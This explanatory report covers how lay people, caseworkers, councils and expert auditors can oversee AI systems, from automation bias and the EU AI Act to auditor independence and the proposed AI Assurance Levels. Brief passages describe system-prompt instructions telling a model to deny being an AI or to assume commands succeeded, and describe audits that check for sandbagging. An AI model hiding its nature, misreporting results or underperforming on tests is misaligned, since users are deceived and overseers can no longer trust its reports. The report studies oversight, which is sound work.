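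The *Crowd-Audited Atlas* notes that users who take part in audits often disagree and may reason from folk theories, which can be wrong about what causes a system's behaviour. In workshops with search engine users, *All Eyes on the Ranker* (2026) found that participants raised harms that technical tests would hardly have anticipated. But they became less critical of one ranking model after it gave them satisfactory results, even though their task was to audit it.

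Most user auditing is not strictly an audit, because users seldom apply stated criteria and are not independent when they examine their own cases. Hale's complaint is very good evidence, but someone else has to establish how many claimants it applies to.

### Models simple enough to read

The third premise also assumes that the system has to be hard to understand. Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, argued in 2019 that organisations making high-stakes decisions should use models that people can read instead of trying to explain models that they cannot. An explanation of an unreadable model is in effect a second, simpler model that imitates it. An organisation could use the imitation in place of the original if it were never wrong, but if it is sometimes wrong, nobody knows which decisions it explains correctly.

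Rudin's main example is a short list of rules, offered as an alternative to COMPAS. It predicts another arrest within two years if the person is a man aged 18 to 20, is aged 21 to 23 with two or three previous offences, or has more than three previous offences. Otherwise it predicts no arrest. Rudin reported that the list was about as accurate as COMPAS on the Broward County data. She suggested banning unreadable models for certain high-stakes decisions where a readable one performs equally well. A milder rule would require anyone selling an unreadable model to report how well a readable one performs.

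A judge reading Rudin's list can see that it treats a 19-year-old man as high risk because of his age and sex, and can ask whether the law allows that, which she could not do with a secret score. But she cannot tell from the list how often its predictions are wrong. The policy also helps only where a good readable model exists, so it would cover the city's fraud score but probably not its letter reader.

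People without specialist training can already read some parts of a modern AI system. A company that builds a product on a language model usually writes a system prompt, which is plain-language instructions that the model receives before the user's first message. Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *AISPA*, examined leaked or published system prompts from 88 commercial products. A language model proposed passages that might protect users or work against them, six trained annotators screened them, and three experts made the final decisions. They found at least one instruction that worked against users in 34 of the products. One such instruction was "NEVER say you are an AI language model or an assistant." Another was to assume that a command had succeeded if the expected output did not appear.

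A councillor could see without an engineer's help what is wrong with an instruction like that in the city's case summariser. Lin and colleagues do not say whether their annotators had a technical background, so the audit does not directly test what laypeople can do. Reading an instruction also does not show whether the model follows it; that requires an outcome audit.

### People who supervise AI advice

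The strongest evidence for the pessimistic conclusion comes from experiments in which people supervise AI recommendations one at a time, as the caseworker in the benefits office does. In 2022 Ben Green reviewed 41 policies that called for human oversight of government algorithms. He concluded that people mostly can't do what these policies expect of them, and that the policies make faulty tools seem legitimate. He proposed that agencies should have to show in advance that their form of oversight works.

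Researchers call one cause automation bias, which *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines as relying too much on automated outputs while discounting information that contradicts them. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) distinguishes errors of commission, in which people follow wrong advice, from errors of omission, in which they miss a problem because the system did not flag it. The caseworker in Hale's case made both kinds of error when he accepted the €810 and never looked for the loan that the summary left out.

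In *No Thoughts Just AI*, Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025) measured the effect in hiring by analysing 1,526 decisions from 528 people recruited online. For each decision, the participant had four minutes to choose three of five candidates for a job. Four candidates were equally qualified, two of them white and two Black, Asian or Hispanic, and the fifth was plainly unsuitable. Choosing three qualified candidates therefore meant taking two from one group and one from the other.

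| Simulated AI advice (high-status jobs) | Estimated chance that the participant favoured white candidates |
|---|---|
| None | 49% |
| Balanced | 49% |
| Moderate bias towards white candidates | 75% |
| Moderate bias towards the other group | 25% |
| Recommends only white candidates | 90% |
| Recommends only the other group | 9% |

Wilson and colleagues based the moderate bias on tests of real language models. Hiring experience made no detectable difference. Even participants who rated the advice as poor changed their choices. When the advice recommended only candidates from the other group, these participants were 44.6% less likely to favour white candidates than with no advice.

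These effects are large, but the study's design gave participants little reason to reject the advice. The four candidates were equally good, so no single choice was a mistake, and the discrimination was visible only in the pattern across choices. Each participant made four choices, only two of them with biased advice, and could hardly have noticed that pattern. An auditor with 20 sets of recommendations could detect it by counting. For high-status jobs with white and Black candidates, the moderately biased AI favoured white candidates 83.5% of the time, or about 17 times in 20. A fair system would favour them at least 17 times in only about one in 780 samples of 20.

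People seem to resist advice more when it can be plainly wrong. In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), participants made their own identification before seeing an AI's recommendation. Members of the public switched to a wrong answer in 9.0% of the relevant cases, and participants from West Point, the US military academy, did so in 3.9%. The gap may come from training or from the kind of people who attend West Point. Committing to an answer first may have helped both groups, since *Trusting the Tool* lists this among the measures that reduce over-reliance. The experiment did not test errors of omission.

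*International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an experiment in which 2,784 people reviewed data labels suggested by an AI. They corrected fewer of its mistakes when a correction took extra work, and when they had a more favourable attitude to AI. According to *Trusting the Tool*, explanations can increase over-reliance, but they reduce it when checking the AI's answer is easy compared with doing the task alone. A link to the scanned letter beside the income figure would therefore probably help the caseworker more than a paragraph on how the letter reader works.

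Supervision can fail even when people do not defer to the AI. The European Commission (2024) described an experiment in which about 1,400 professionals in Italy and Germany made hiring or lending decisions with advice from either a fair or a biased AI, and reported that they largely ignored the advice. The Commission's 2025 summary added that they were just as likely to follow the biased AI as the fair one. The professionals could not, or at least did not, tell the biased AI from the fair one. Habits can also change over time, and *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) cites a 2018 study of judges in Kentucky who adjusted to a risk tool's recommendations and then drifted back to their earlier habits.

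Some results are more encouraging. Kaya and Bogers (2026), in *Human, Algorithm, or Both?*, compared lists of candidates on a working recruitment platform and found that those compiled by human recruiters were fairer by gender than those from the AI alone, especially when the recruiters deliberated longer. In the experiment by Daish and colleagues, 48 non-experts made parole decisions about fictional prisoners. They showed less ethnic and sex bias when they had AI recommendations with a chart warning of possible ethnic bias than when they decided alone. But the improvement over recommendations without the chart was marginal, and a random number generator had produced the warnings. The recommendations were also balanced by design, so the participants never had to detect a biased system.

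On the whole, the experiments are good evidence against relying on a hurried person to catch faults one decision at a time, but they are much weaker evidence of how an auditor would do with a sample of decisions, a stated criterion and a month to work.

### What EU law requires of human overseers

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The people assigned to oversee a system must be able to understand its capacities and limits, notice malfunctions, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. They must also be able to remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output.

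*Article 26* sets the duties of the deployer, here the city. The city must choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, and support them. It must monitor the system and suspend its use if it has reason to think that the system, even when used as instructed, may present a risk as the Act defines the term. It must keep the logs under its control for at least six months unless other law provides otherwise. It must also tell people like Hale that it uses such a system in decisions about them, which gives them a better chance of reporting a fault.

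None of these duties applies yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), adopted in July, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, including decisions on public benefits, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products such as medical devices. Systems already in use on the relevant date fall under the rules only if their design later changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. The city could therefore run its present system until then without meeting either article. The regulation also softened a general duty on AI literacy. Organisations must now support their staff in learning about AI, but need not guarantee that anyone reaches a particular level.

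If people who thought the advice was poor were still swayed by it, making them aware of automation bias is a weak remedy. *Automation bias in the AI Act* argues that the Act, by focusing on providers, neglects how design and context cause the bias, and that the awareness requirement will be hard to enforce. Neither article of the Act sets a minimum time for each case. The city could train its caseworkers and give them the power to overrule the system, but still assign them so many claims that they read only the summary.

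Oversight under these articles is not an audit either, because the caseworker is part of the process an auditor would examine. Among other things, the auditor would need to find out whether the caseworker ever overrules the system.

### Which questions a non-specialist can answer

The answer depends on the question and on the material to hand. For the benefits office, it might look like this:

| Question | Can a non-specialist answer it? |
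|---|---|
| Did the office use the income this claimant reported? | Yes, with the letter and the recorded figure |
| Did the caseworker open the letter? | Yes, if the office kept a log |
| Is it worse to accuse an honest claimant or to miss a fraud? | Yes, and the decision belongs to elected councillors |
| Does the fraud score wrongly flag more than 3% of honest claimants? | Yes, once a statistician has drawn the sample and someone has established who was honest |
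| Does the system make a serious mistake in fewer than one in 1,000 claims? | Only with thousands of cases, and only for mistakes that a layperson would recognise |
| Why did the letter reader take a 3 for an 8? | No |
| Will the next version cope with photographed letters? | No, though she can ask whether anyone has tested it on them |

An auditor needs answers to nearly all of these questions before signing a conclusion about the whole system, so a non-specialist could not responsibly sign one alone. The judge hearing Hale's appeal can decide it with answers to the first two.

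## When it is reasonable to trust an expert one cannot check

A councillor who cannot responsibly sign an audit of the whole benefits office has to rely on someone who can. Epistemic dependence means holding a belief because an expert holds it, without being able to assess the expert's evidence. Giddens thought such trust always includes some faith. Whether the trust is reasonable depends on what the layperson can find out about the expert.

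### Hardwig's case for deferring

In *Epistemic Dependence* (1985), the philosopher John Hardwig argued that deferring to an expert can be more rational than judging for oneself. He began by observing that people have little evidence for most of their beliefs. For example, he believed that relativity physics was correct, but he had struggled with freshman calculus and doubted that he could ever follow the proof.

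A person who cannot check a claim can still have good reasons to believe that someone else has good reasons for it. The councillor has never tested a speech recogniser, but she can know that an auditor spent three months doing so. Hardwig treats an expert as someone who has carried out a sustained and systematic inquiry. Experts can be wrong, but on questions that need such inquiry, they are less likely to be wrong than people who have not done it. Since nobody has time to become competent in every field, a person who insisted on judging everything alone would end up with cruder and less reliable beliefs. Hardwig concludes that laypeople should usually not make up their own minds on such questions, and that they may raise objections but must let the experts judge them.

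Suppose the councillor correctly judges whether a system is safe in 60% of cases by reading the documents herself, and a good auditor does so in 90%. Over 100 systems, she would make 40 mistakes alone and 10 by deferring to the auditor. If she accepted the auditor's verdict only when she already agreed with it, she would always follow her own judgement and still make 40 mistakes.

Experts depend on each other too. Hardwig described a physics article with 99 authors, many of whom would not have known how their colleagues had arrived at a given number. He saw two ways to describe such cases. Either a person can know something without having the evidence for it, or only the group knows it. The benefits office audit is a smaller example, because the lead auditor who signs the report takes the speech specialist's results on trust. A council with questions about the call transcriber should therefore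 ask the speech specialist.

Hardwig also claimed that a layperson's reasons for believing an expert are not evidence for what the expert says. *Experts, Evidence, and Epistemic Independence* (Almassi, 2007) argues that they are. Almassi seems right about a councillor who has seen no other evidence, since learning that a competent auditor approved the system should make her more confident in it. But Hardwig was right that her belief adds nothing to the auditor's evidence. If she tells a colleague that the system is safe, the colleague should not count her belief as a second audit.

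Willard (1990), in *Authority*, accepted that public decision-makers cannot avoid depending on experts, and did not think they could realistically master every field. But he warned that deference tends to close off debate. A council might stop discussing the fraud score once an auditor had approved it, even though the auditor had no authority to decide how many false accusations are acceptable.

### The objection that deference is blind

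Hardwig conceded that laypeople who do not know an expert's reasons are also badly placed to tell whether the person is an expert, though their questions might expose a few obvious frauds. He later called this kind of trust blind. Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, objected that it is hard to see how blind trust can be rationally justified.

Hardwig's partial answer is that even a lesser expert's opinion is better than a layperson's. Whether this is true depends on how bad the lesser experts are. Suppose half of all auditors are right 90% of the time and the other half guess, so they are right 50% of the time. A councillor who is right 60% of the time on her own would do better to trust an auditor picked at random, who would be right 70% of the time. But if the bad auditors had reasons to mislead her and were right only 20% of the time, an auditor picked at random would be right only 55% of the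 time, and she would do better to rely on her own judgement.

Mizrahi rejects the premise that an expert's opinion makes a claim significantly more likely to be true, citing studies in which experts did not do significantly better than novices. This conclusion is too general if only some fields produce real expertise. According to *Trustworthy experts and untrustworthy experts*, real expertise can develop only where signs and outcomes are reliably related and people can learn the relationship. Someone who checks typed figures against scanned letters learns within minutes whether she was right, but someone who predicts how a fraud score will behave after three more updates may never find out.

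Kappel (2014) argues in *Believing on Trust* that the kind of trust Hardwig described can give people justified beliefs and knowledge. Machery (2025), in *Science Without Trust*, asks whether people need trust at all. He distinguishes trusting a source, which means assuming that it has good reasons for what it reports, from relying on it, which means assuming only that it can find good reasons and is trying to. For example, a lost hiker may rely on a stranger's uncertain directions and ask again at the next opportunity. Machery was writing about how scientists treat each other, but a council could likewise rely on one audit to keep using the fraud score for six months while it orders a second audit. It would still need reliable signs that the auditor was competent and honest, so it would still have to choose between auditors.

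### Two conflicting audits

Goldman concentrated on the case of a novice facing two experts who disagree, where Hardwig had least to offer. Hardwig advised the novice to follow the better expert if the novice can rank them, and otherwise to suspend belief or choose on an admittedly non-rational basis. A council can suspend belief, but the office must still decide whether to use the fraud score tomorrow.

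Goldman listed five kinds of evidence that a novice might use: the experts' arguments, agreement from other experts, appraisals by those who assess or credential experts, the experts' interests, and their track records. Suppose two firms, Alder and Birch, have audited the city's fraud score against the contract's 3% limit on honest claimants rated high risk.

| | Alder | Birch |
|---|---|---|
| Who paid | The supplier | A tenants' charity |
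| Claims tested | 5,000 from other cities | 2,000 from this city |
| Version tested | The current one | Last year's |
| Honest claimants rated high risk | 2% | 5% |
| Conclusion | Within the limit | Over the limit |

With samples this large, chance alone would be very unlikely to produce this gap. Both firms may have measured correctly, and the councillor can see without technical training that neither tested the current version on the city's own claims.

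Goldman calls statements that only experts can assess esoteric, and those that outsiders can check exoteric. For the councillor, a claim about which version a firm tested is exoteric, while a claim about how the model weighs correlated inputs is esoteric. Even when she cannot assess the firms' claims, she can watch how they argue. If Alder answers every objection and Birch answers none, that is some evidence that Alder knows more. Goldman considers speed and fluency much weaker signs, because skilled debaters can seem better informed than they are.

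Levy (2024), in *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem*, thinks this kind of evidence is of little use in a serious dispute, because he expects well-prepared debaters to outshine genuine experts unless the experts are also skilled at debating. The evidence is weaker still when the dispute is about AI. A firm can have a language model draft a fluent reply to every objection, and a firm with the right expertise may fail to answer because it lacks access. If the supplier refused to let Birch test the current version, Birch could not say whether the update had fixed the problem, however good its staff were. The councillor should therefore ask why a firm has not answered before she counts its silence against it.

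### What agreement among auditors is worth

Suppose the councillor looks for other opinions and finds that several firms have approved a system. Their agreement should reassure her less if they could all have made the same mistake.

Start with even odds that a system is safe, and with auditors who are each right 90% of the time. An auditor approves a safe system with probability 0.9 and an unsafe one with probability 0.1, so one approval multiplies the odds by 0.9/0.1, or 9. If *X* and *Y* are two auditors' approvals, the general rule is:

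odds after both = odds before × P(*X* | safe)/P(*X* | unsafe) × P(*Y* | safe, *X*)/P(*Y* | unsafe, *X*)

The last fraction is the probability that the second auditor approves a safe system divided by the probability that they approve an unsafe one, given in both cases that the first auditor approved the system. If the auditors' errors are independent, this fraction is also 9. Three approvals then give odds of 9 × 9 × 9, or 729 to 1.

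If all three auditors use the same test suite and share all its errors, then once the first has approved the system, the other two are certain to approve it whether it is safe or not. Each later fraction is therefore 1/1, and the odds are 9 × 1 × 1, or 9 to 1. Two independent approvals and one independent rejection would give the same odds, since the rejection divides the odds by 9.

Real auditors probably fall between these extremes. Suppose a shared test suite determines all three verdicts in some proportion of cases, and the auditors work independently in the rest.

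| Cases decided by the shared suite | Odds that the system is safe | Unsafe systems among those all three approve |
|---|---|---|
| None | 729 to 1 | 1 in 730 |
| 1% | 367 to 1 | 1 in 368 |
| 10% | 68 to 1 | 1 in 69 |
| 50% | 16 to 1 | 1 in 17 |
| All | 9 to 1 | 1 in 10 |

Even a 1% overlap in three auditors' weaknesses halves the odds that a system they all approve is safe. Three independent auditors rarely make the same mistake, so a small shared weakness soon accounts for most of the unsafe systems they all approve.

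Goldman's example of complete dependence was a guru whose followers believe whatever he believes. Barnett's *Belief Dependence* shows that opinions can be completely dependent even when nobody copies anyone. Barnett imagines millions of people who judge the sex of a chicken by its strut, using a method that is right 90% of the time and that nobody can misapply. One person who uses a different but equally reliable method disagrees with them all. Barnett argues that an outsider should consider the two answers equally likely, because anyone who knew the method could have predicted that the millions would agree with one another. Likewise, if three more firms ran the same tests as Alder on the same 5,000 claims and sided with it, the four firms would count as one opinion against Birch's.

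Agreement by itself does not show that auditors are dependent on one another. Three independent auditors who are each right 90% of the time will all approve about 73% of safe systems. The councillor has to ask what each firm did, and whether it could have found a fault that the others missed.

*When experts disagree* (2006) denies that Goldman's principle about non-independent opinions is true in general. Barnett discusses a related objection from the philosopher Jennifer Lackey that someone who follows another person's opinion may first have checked whether that person is reliable. An auditor who examined the shared test suite and could have rejected it does give the council some further evidence, but Barnett replies that this evidence comes from the auditor's examination. Once the council knows that the auditor found the suite sound, learning that the auditor also ran it and got the same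 result gives it no further evidence.

Levy's objection is more practical. Scientists rightly depend on each other's work all the time, and an outsider cannot easily tell when they depend on it too much. This is hard to judge when the dependence comes from shared training or assumptions, but the councillor needs no expertise to ask each firm which test suite it used and who supplied the data. If the firms all give the same answers, she could pay another auditor to compare 300 of the city's letters with the recorded figures by hand, which would reveal misread incomes that the suite had missed.

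### Credentials, interests and track records

Goldman treats a credential as a form of agreement, because the people who award it usually check that candidates share their methods and basic beliefs. If the designers of a test suite also certify auditors to use it, a certificate is not an independent reason to believe the suite's results. Credentials in AI auditing are also new, so few people have been able to compare certified auditors' verdicts with what happened later.

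Levy argues that asking other experts to appraise the rivals may leave the novice with a similar problem, since the novice must then decide whose appraisals to trust. He objects to relying on credentials because people on both sides of long-running disputes have excellent ones. *Expert authority and its assessment* (2025) adds a distinction between being an expert and having authority on a particular question, which also requires a well-founded belief about that question. Alder's lead auditor may be an outstanding statistician, but she has tested none of this city's claims.

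The councillor can more easily find out about an expert's interests. Goldman cites a 1999 study of published research on new cancer drugs. It found that 38% of reports sponsored by nonprofit organisations reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. The companies may have chosen to fund studies of more promising drugs, so bias may not explain the whole difference.

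When an auditor leans towards approval, their approvals can be less informative and their rejections more informative, even if they are right just as often. Suppose an auditor approves 99% of safe systems and 19% of unsafe ones. If half the systems are safe, this auditor is right 90% of the time, as the auditors in the earlier calculation were. But an approval moves even odds only to about 5 to 1 in favour of safety, instead of 9 to 1, while a rejection moves them to 81 to 1 against. So if Alder, paid by the supplier, had reported a breach, the council should have taken it very seriously.

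Birch's client, the charity, also has an interest if it campaigns against fraud scores. Levy expects that in most serious disputes each side can accuse the other of bias, and the novice cannot weigh the accusations. The problem is worse in AI because many of the people who understand the most advanced models have worked for the companies that build them. A council would lose much of the available knowledge if it excluded all these people, but might not notice a bias they shared if it accepted them all.

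Goldman thought that track records might be the novice's best evidence. He gives the example of a prediction that a solar eclipse will occur over Santa Fe, New Mexico, on 22 April 2130. Few people today could work out whether this is true, but anyone in Santa Fe on that day will be able to see whether it happens. Someone who repeatedly gets such predictions right must know something that others do not. Similarly, a person who cannot repair an air conditioner can tell whether it works after the repair.

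AI auditors have short track records. To be 95% confident that an auditor is right at least 90% of the time, the council would need about 29 past verdicts, all confirmed correct. Suppose Alder has only five, all confirmed correct. An auditor who is right only 70% of the time would get five out of five about 17% of the time, so such a record does little to distinguish a good auditor from a mediocre one. AI systems also change, and an auditor who succeeded with an older kind of model may not succeed with a new one.

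Confirming the verdicts is also difficult. Levy observes that if a mechanic replaces the brake pads and the new ones work, the driver has evidence that the mechanic can fit brake pads, but not that the old ones needed replacing. Similarly, an auditor who approved the fraud score will seem to have been right if the honest claimants it wrongly flags never complain.

Of the five kinds of evidence, credentials and track records are therefore the weakest for AI at present. Interests are easy to discover but often give reasons both to trust an expert and to doubt them. The councillor can learn most from the parts of the arguments she can check herself, and from agreement between auditors who used different methods.

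### Who audits the auditors

If the council cannot check Alder's work, it might hire a second firm to review it. But it cannot check the second firm's work either, so it would need a third, and so on. Hardwig pointed out that asking one expert about another only extends and refines a layperson's reliance on experts. If every auditor needed another auditor's approval before anyone could reasonably rely on it, nobody could ever reasonably rely on an audit.

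Goldman's account of track records shows that laypeople do not need another expert to give them a reason to rely on an expert when they can see the outcome for themselves. The regress assumes that they always do. Once laypeople have confirmed a few experts in this way, they can give some credit to the people those experts trained or recommended. This chain starts from many confirmed successes in medicine or engineering but from few in AI auditing, where the outcomes are sometimes disputed. Levy gives the example of COVID-19 lockdowns, where experts still disagree about how many deaths the policy prevented or caused. The benefits office could have a similar dispute over which claimants were honest.

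Rival experts can end the regress by checking each other, without needing a higher authority. Hardwig noted that bias matters less among experts, because they can test an argument instead of taking it on trust. Birch has the skill to find errors in Alder's work, and a reason to publish those errors if it wants Alder's clients. The check fails if the supplier gives only one firm access, or if both firms hope to be hired by the same companies and avoid embarrassing them. It also fails if the firms disagree over something so technical that the council cannot tell which is right.

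Liability gives an auditor a reason to be careful, and a layperson can understand that reason without being able to assess the audit. Suppose thorough testing costs Alder €40,000 and a negligent approval would make it liable for €500,000 in damages. If skipping the tests leads to a successful claim 5% of the time, the expected cost is €25,000, and Alder saves money by skipping them. At 10%, the expected cost is €50,000, and thorough testing is cheaper. Liability therefore encourages careful auditing only if injured people discover the harm, can trace it to the audit and can afford to sue. Dora Hale may not even know that an audit took place. Liability is also a weaker incentive if Alder's contract caps its damages or Alder has too little money to pay them.

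A court would often need expert witnesses to decide whether Alder had been negligent, and would then face the novice's problem again. Goldman points out that jurors cannot investigate the witnesses' track records, and that a witness whom defendants regularly hire has a financial interest in giving them strong testimony.

Levy concludes from such difficulties that Goldman's five kinds of evidence do not give trust a foundation. People use them to extend trust they already have, for example from a university they respect to its graduates. If they trust the wrong institutions, checking credentials will lead them to the wrong experts. In *Knowledge about skepticism*, a response to critics, he does not deny that people can gain knowledge from experts, but he doubts that applying these criteria justifies it. He proposes changing the environment so that signs of trustworthiness match reliability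 more closely, as trade associations and government rules once did for buyers who no longer knew the sellers personally.

Levy's argument is strongest for disputes like the one over climate change, where a layperson cannot produce new evidence. A council that commissions an audit can obtain new evidence by requiring Alder and Birch to test the current version on the same new sample of the city's claims, and to agree beforehand on how to decide which claimants were honest. It can also set a test to which it already knows the answer. For example, an official could change the recorded income in 20 out of 500 old claims, keep a list of the changes, and give both firms the letters and the altered records. If Birch found 19 of the errors and Alder found eight, a councillor could compare the firms without understanding their methods. The result would not show how well either firm could detect faults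 that nobody at the council knew how to plant, such as a bias in the fraud score. For those, the council would still depend on the firms' other evidence.

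## Where auditors and public agencies get their expertise

The council in the invented city could compare Alder with Birch only because two competent firms existed, had staff to spare and could access the system. Few real agencies can count on all of this. An agency that lacks the expertise can employ specialists, rely on private or non-profit auditors, or leave the audits to private firms that a public body approves and checks.

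### Employing, hiring or supervising specialists

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) keeps its expertise in-house, and its own staff decide whether a drug may go on sale. According to *Independent AI auditors have a recruitment problem* (Irwin, 2026), most people working on independent AI auditing in the United States assume that government could not do the same for AI. They expect bureaucracy to make it too slow and politics to obstruct its staffing and funding. Their doubts are unsurprising because they work on the alternative, but money does constrain the states.

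The European Union has invested more in public expertise. In June it appointed 60 independent experts to advise on its AI Act, according to *California is deciding who may verify AI* (Stan, 2026). But its AI Office has still contracted METR, a small Californian non-profit that tests advanced AI models, to advise it on assessing the risk that people lose control of an AI system.

The benefits office might find it cheaper to hire a specialist for short periods or share one than to employ its own. Suppose, to use invented figures, that employing a speech specialist costs €80,000 a year and the city needs her for three weeks a year to audit the call transcriber. Hiring her for 15 days at €2,000 a day would cost €30,000. If ten cities employed her together, each would pay €8,000, and the audits would take 30 weeks of her year.

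Companies often choose their outside auditors, pay them or decide what they may see. *Outsider Oversight* (2022) cites clear precedents in other fields for each of these arrangements compromising an auditor. Strange Loop Canon's *Who Audits the Auditors?* describes a field experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, where environmental auditors certified whether firms complied with the rules. Their reports were less reliable when the firms selected and paid them.

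Supervising auditors is meant to limit this problem. Private firms audit the accounts of American listed companies, and the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), a non-profit, oversees those firms. Brundage and colleagues want a similar "auditor of auditors" for AI, with the power to withdraw a firm's accreditation. Such a body would also need people who can recognise a bad audit.

| Arrangement | Example | Who usually chooses the auditor | Main weakness |
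|---|---|---|---|
| Specialists inside the agency | Drug reviewers at the FDA | The agency | Bureaucracy and tight budgets |
| Private or non-profit auditors | METR's reviews of AI companies | The audited company | Dependence on that company for access or money |
| Private auditors under a public supervisor | Accounting firms under the PCAOB | The audited company, among approved firms | A supervisor that cannot check the work, or does not |

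### The four AI Assurance Levels

An agency needs to know how much confidence an audit deserves, whichever arrangement it chooses. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) for audits of the companies that build the most advanced models. At each higher level, the auditor gets more access and takes less on trust.

| Level | What the auditor can examine | What the auditor takes on trust | Example of a conclusion |
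|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | The outputs of several versions of one system, with safety filters on or off, and a little internal information | Most of the company's statements about its training and practices | Three weeks of testing produced no evidence that the system can reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack |
| AAL-2, moderate | Some inner workings of the main systems, samples of logs, records of decisions and incidents, and staff in several departments | That the samples are representative and the company is not actively deceiving the auditor | The company's own tests gave the same results when repeated, and it followed its release procedure for this model |
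| AAL-3, high | The inner workings of every model, and any process or decision, over several years | That the monitoring works and at least one auditor is honest and competent | The company has made no undisclosed training run above an agreed size |
| AAL-4, very high | All of this, plus the hardware, tamper-evident records and unannounced inspections | That nobody has a wholly new way to evade the checks or break well-studied cryptography | The company kept to agreed limits, even allowing for attempts to cheat |

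An audit at AAL-1 usually takes a few weeks. Brundage and colleagues estimate, with very high uncertainty, that it would cost $300,000 to $600,000. It can find dangerous abilities that standard tests bring out, but may miss those that appear only after skilled prompting. Auditors also learn little about the company's other systems. In some other fields, such a limited examination would not count as an audit.

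An AAL-2 audit takes months and might cost $1 million or more. The auditor relies mainly on evidence she has checked herself. For example, she confirms that the model she tested is the one customers use, and looks for sandbagging, in which a model performs worse on a test than it could. She can detect carelessness or selective reporting of test results, but probably not a long-running effort to hide something.

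The same distinction applies to the benefits office, although Brundage and colleagues did not design the levels for organisations like it. For limited assurance, an auditor might test the letter reader through the supplier's demonstration account and accept the supplier's word that the city runs the same version. For moderate assurance, she would check the version in the city's own logs, repeat some of the supplier's tests and ask caseworkers how often they open the original letters.

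In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues judged AAL-3 very difficult at best and AAL-4 infeasible. One obstacle is that an auditor cannot rule out a secret training run without accounting for how the company used its computing power. Suppose a company has 100,000 AI chips and can explain what 92% of them did over 90 days. The other 8,000 could have supplied about 17 million chip-hours of computation. They might have been idle or under repair, or they might have trained an undisclosed model.

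Auditors cannot rely on a company's own logs if the company may be lying. They would need cryptographic evidence linking the logs to the computation that took place, and the tools for this are still immature. They would also need a way to examine valuable models without leaking them. Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute have tested one such method, but only on small systems that were not in use.

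AAL-3 also depends on institutions that mostly do not exist yet. Someone other than the audited company would have to pay for the audits, and an oversight body would have to inspect them and read the full reports. AAL-4 would add several audit teams that share no tools or suppliers, and laboratory tests that destroy sample chips to look for tampering. Brundage and colleagues thought AAL-3 might be possible by early 2027 and AAL-4 by late 2027 if large investments began soon, but called both dates uncertain. Either level could cost several million dollars a year.

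They recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for advanced AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. Audits at either level can catch mistakes but are not a good way to catch fraud. A government that suspects a company of deliberate deception therefore cannot yet commission an audit that would determine whether it occurred.

### Too few auditors

Even the feasible levels need people with rare skills. Kevin Frazier, a law professor at the University of Texas, told Irwin that very few people can answer the technical questions and the related ones about how AI companies govern themselves. Irwin concludes that too few such people exist for the strictest proposals, and that training more may take longer than many expect.

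METR's hiring difficulties suggest that money alone will not quickly solve the shortage of expertise. The Chinese financial site 金融界, citing Business Insider, reported in *年薪50万美元都招不到人，AI安全行业陷入人才短缺困境* (2026) that METR had 35 staff and offered salaries of up to $503,000. METR's founder, Beth Barnes, said it could raise the funds it needed but could not find enough people.

In October METR arranged for six of its staff to work at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, with access similar to an employee's. If each of the six companies that promised the White House they would hire outside auditors needed a team that size, the teams would total 36 people, one more than METR's entire staff in the summer. This gives a sense of how small the field is, though it does not measure the shortage, because other organisations do similar work.

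The size of the shortage also depends on the assurance level. Suppose a country has 100 qualified auditors who each work 44 weeks a year, for a total of 4,400 weeks of work. If an AAL-1 audit takes four people six weeks, the 100 auditors could complete 183 a year. If an AAL-2 audit takes eight people 26 weeks, they could complete 21. If a legislature requires more audits than the available auditors can do well, the audits may be shallower.

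Nat Purser, director of US policy at the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), called continuous auditing "a really intensive ask", but thought the difficulty could be overcome with a concerted effort. AVERI, where Brundage works, designs standards for AI audits and so has an interest in the field's growth, but its proposals do address the shortage of expertise. Brundage and colleagues recommend accreditation with separate specialties, and want firms to subcontract or form consortia when they lack a skill.

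Representative Sara Jacobs told Irwin that she and Representative Don Beyer were drafting a federal bill under which government would do some of the work until enough independent auditors were available. The government would need expertise that many supporters of private auditing think it cannot build.

### Matching the developers role for role

Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited about 30 AI companies, argues that an audit team must match the development team role for role (Krywko, *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, *Scientific American*, September 2026). If the audit team lacks a role, he argues, nobody can audit that part of the work.

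Chiodo's claim is too strong if taken literally, since anyone holding Dora Hale's letter can spot the misread income. It is more convincing when applied to the decisions behind the results. To judge whether engineers tested the letter reader on a suitable range of handwriting, or whether the next version will handle photographs, an audit team needs someone who has done similar work.

Copying the development team can also reproduce its gaps. If the supplier of the entitlement program employed nobody who knew benefits law, an audit team with the same roles would have nobody who knew it either. A team with every role can still fail, as the programmers and law students who misread the bankruptcy statute did, so someone has to check the points where one specialist's work passes to another.

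An auditor can cover the same roles as a developer with fewer people, though. Suppose a developer has 30 specialist roles, and an audit needs an expert in each for two weeks. Thirty experts working 44 weeks a year could complete 22 such audits, even if the developers employed thousands of people. Subcontracting could make this practical if the same 30 people are free to work for different auditors and do not all have ties to the companies they examine.

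### Access and independence

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that outside evaluators work inside AI companies. At Anthropic they would have about the same access as the company's risk teams and the right to publish their findings. Chiodo told Krywko that this was "extremely naive". He thinks auditors mainly need to talk to staff, because a huge archive can be as useless to them as no access. One person working full time would need almost 17 years to read a million documents at two minutes each. Software can narrow the search, but a knowledgeable employee may be able to point to the right document at once.

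Auditors can also become too close to staff. Chiodo describes auditors who get a badge and a desk, join the Friday drinks and become reluctant to criticise people they now think of as friends. Lilian Edwards, an emerita law professor at Newcastle University, called the arrangement "an absolute recipe for cultural capture".

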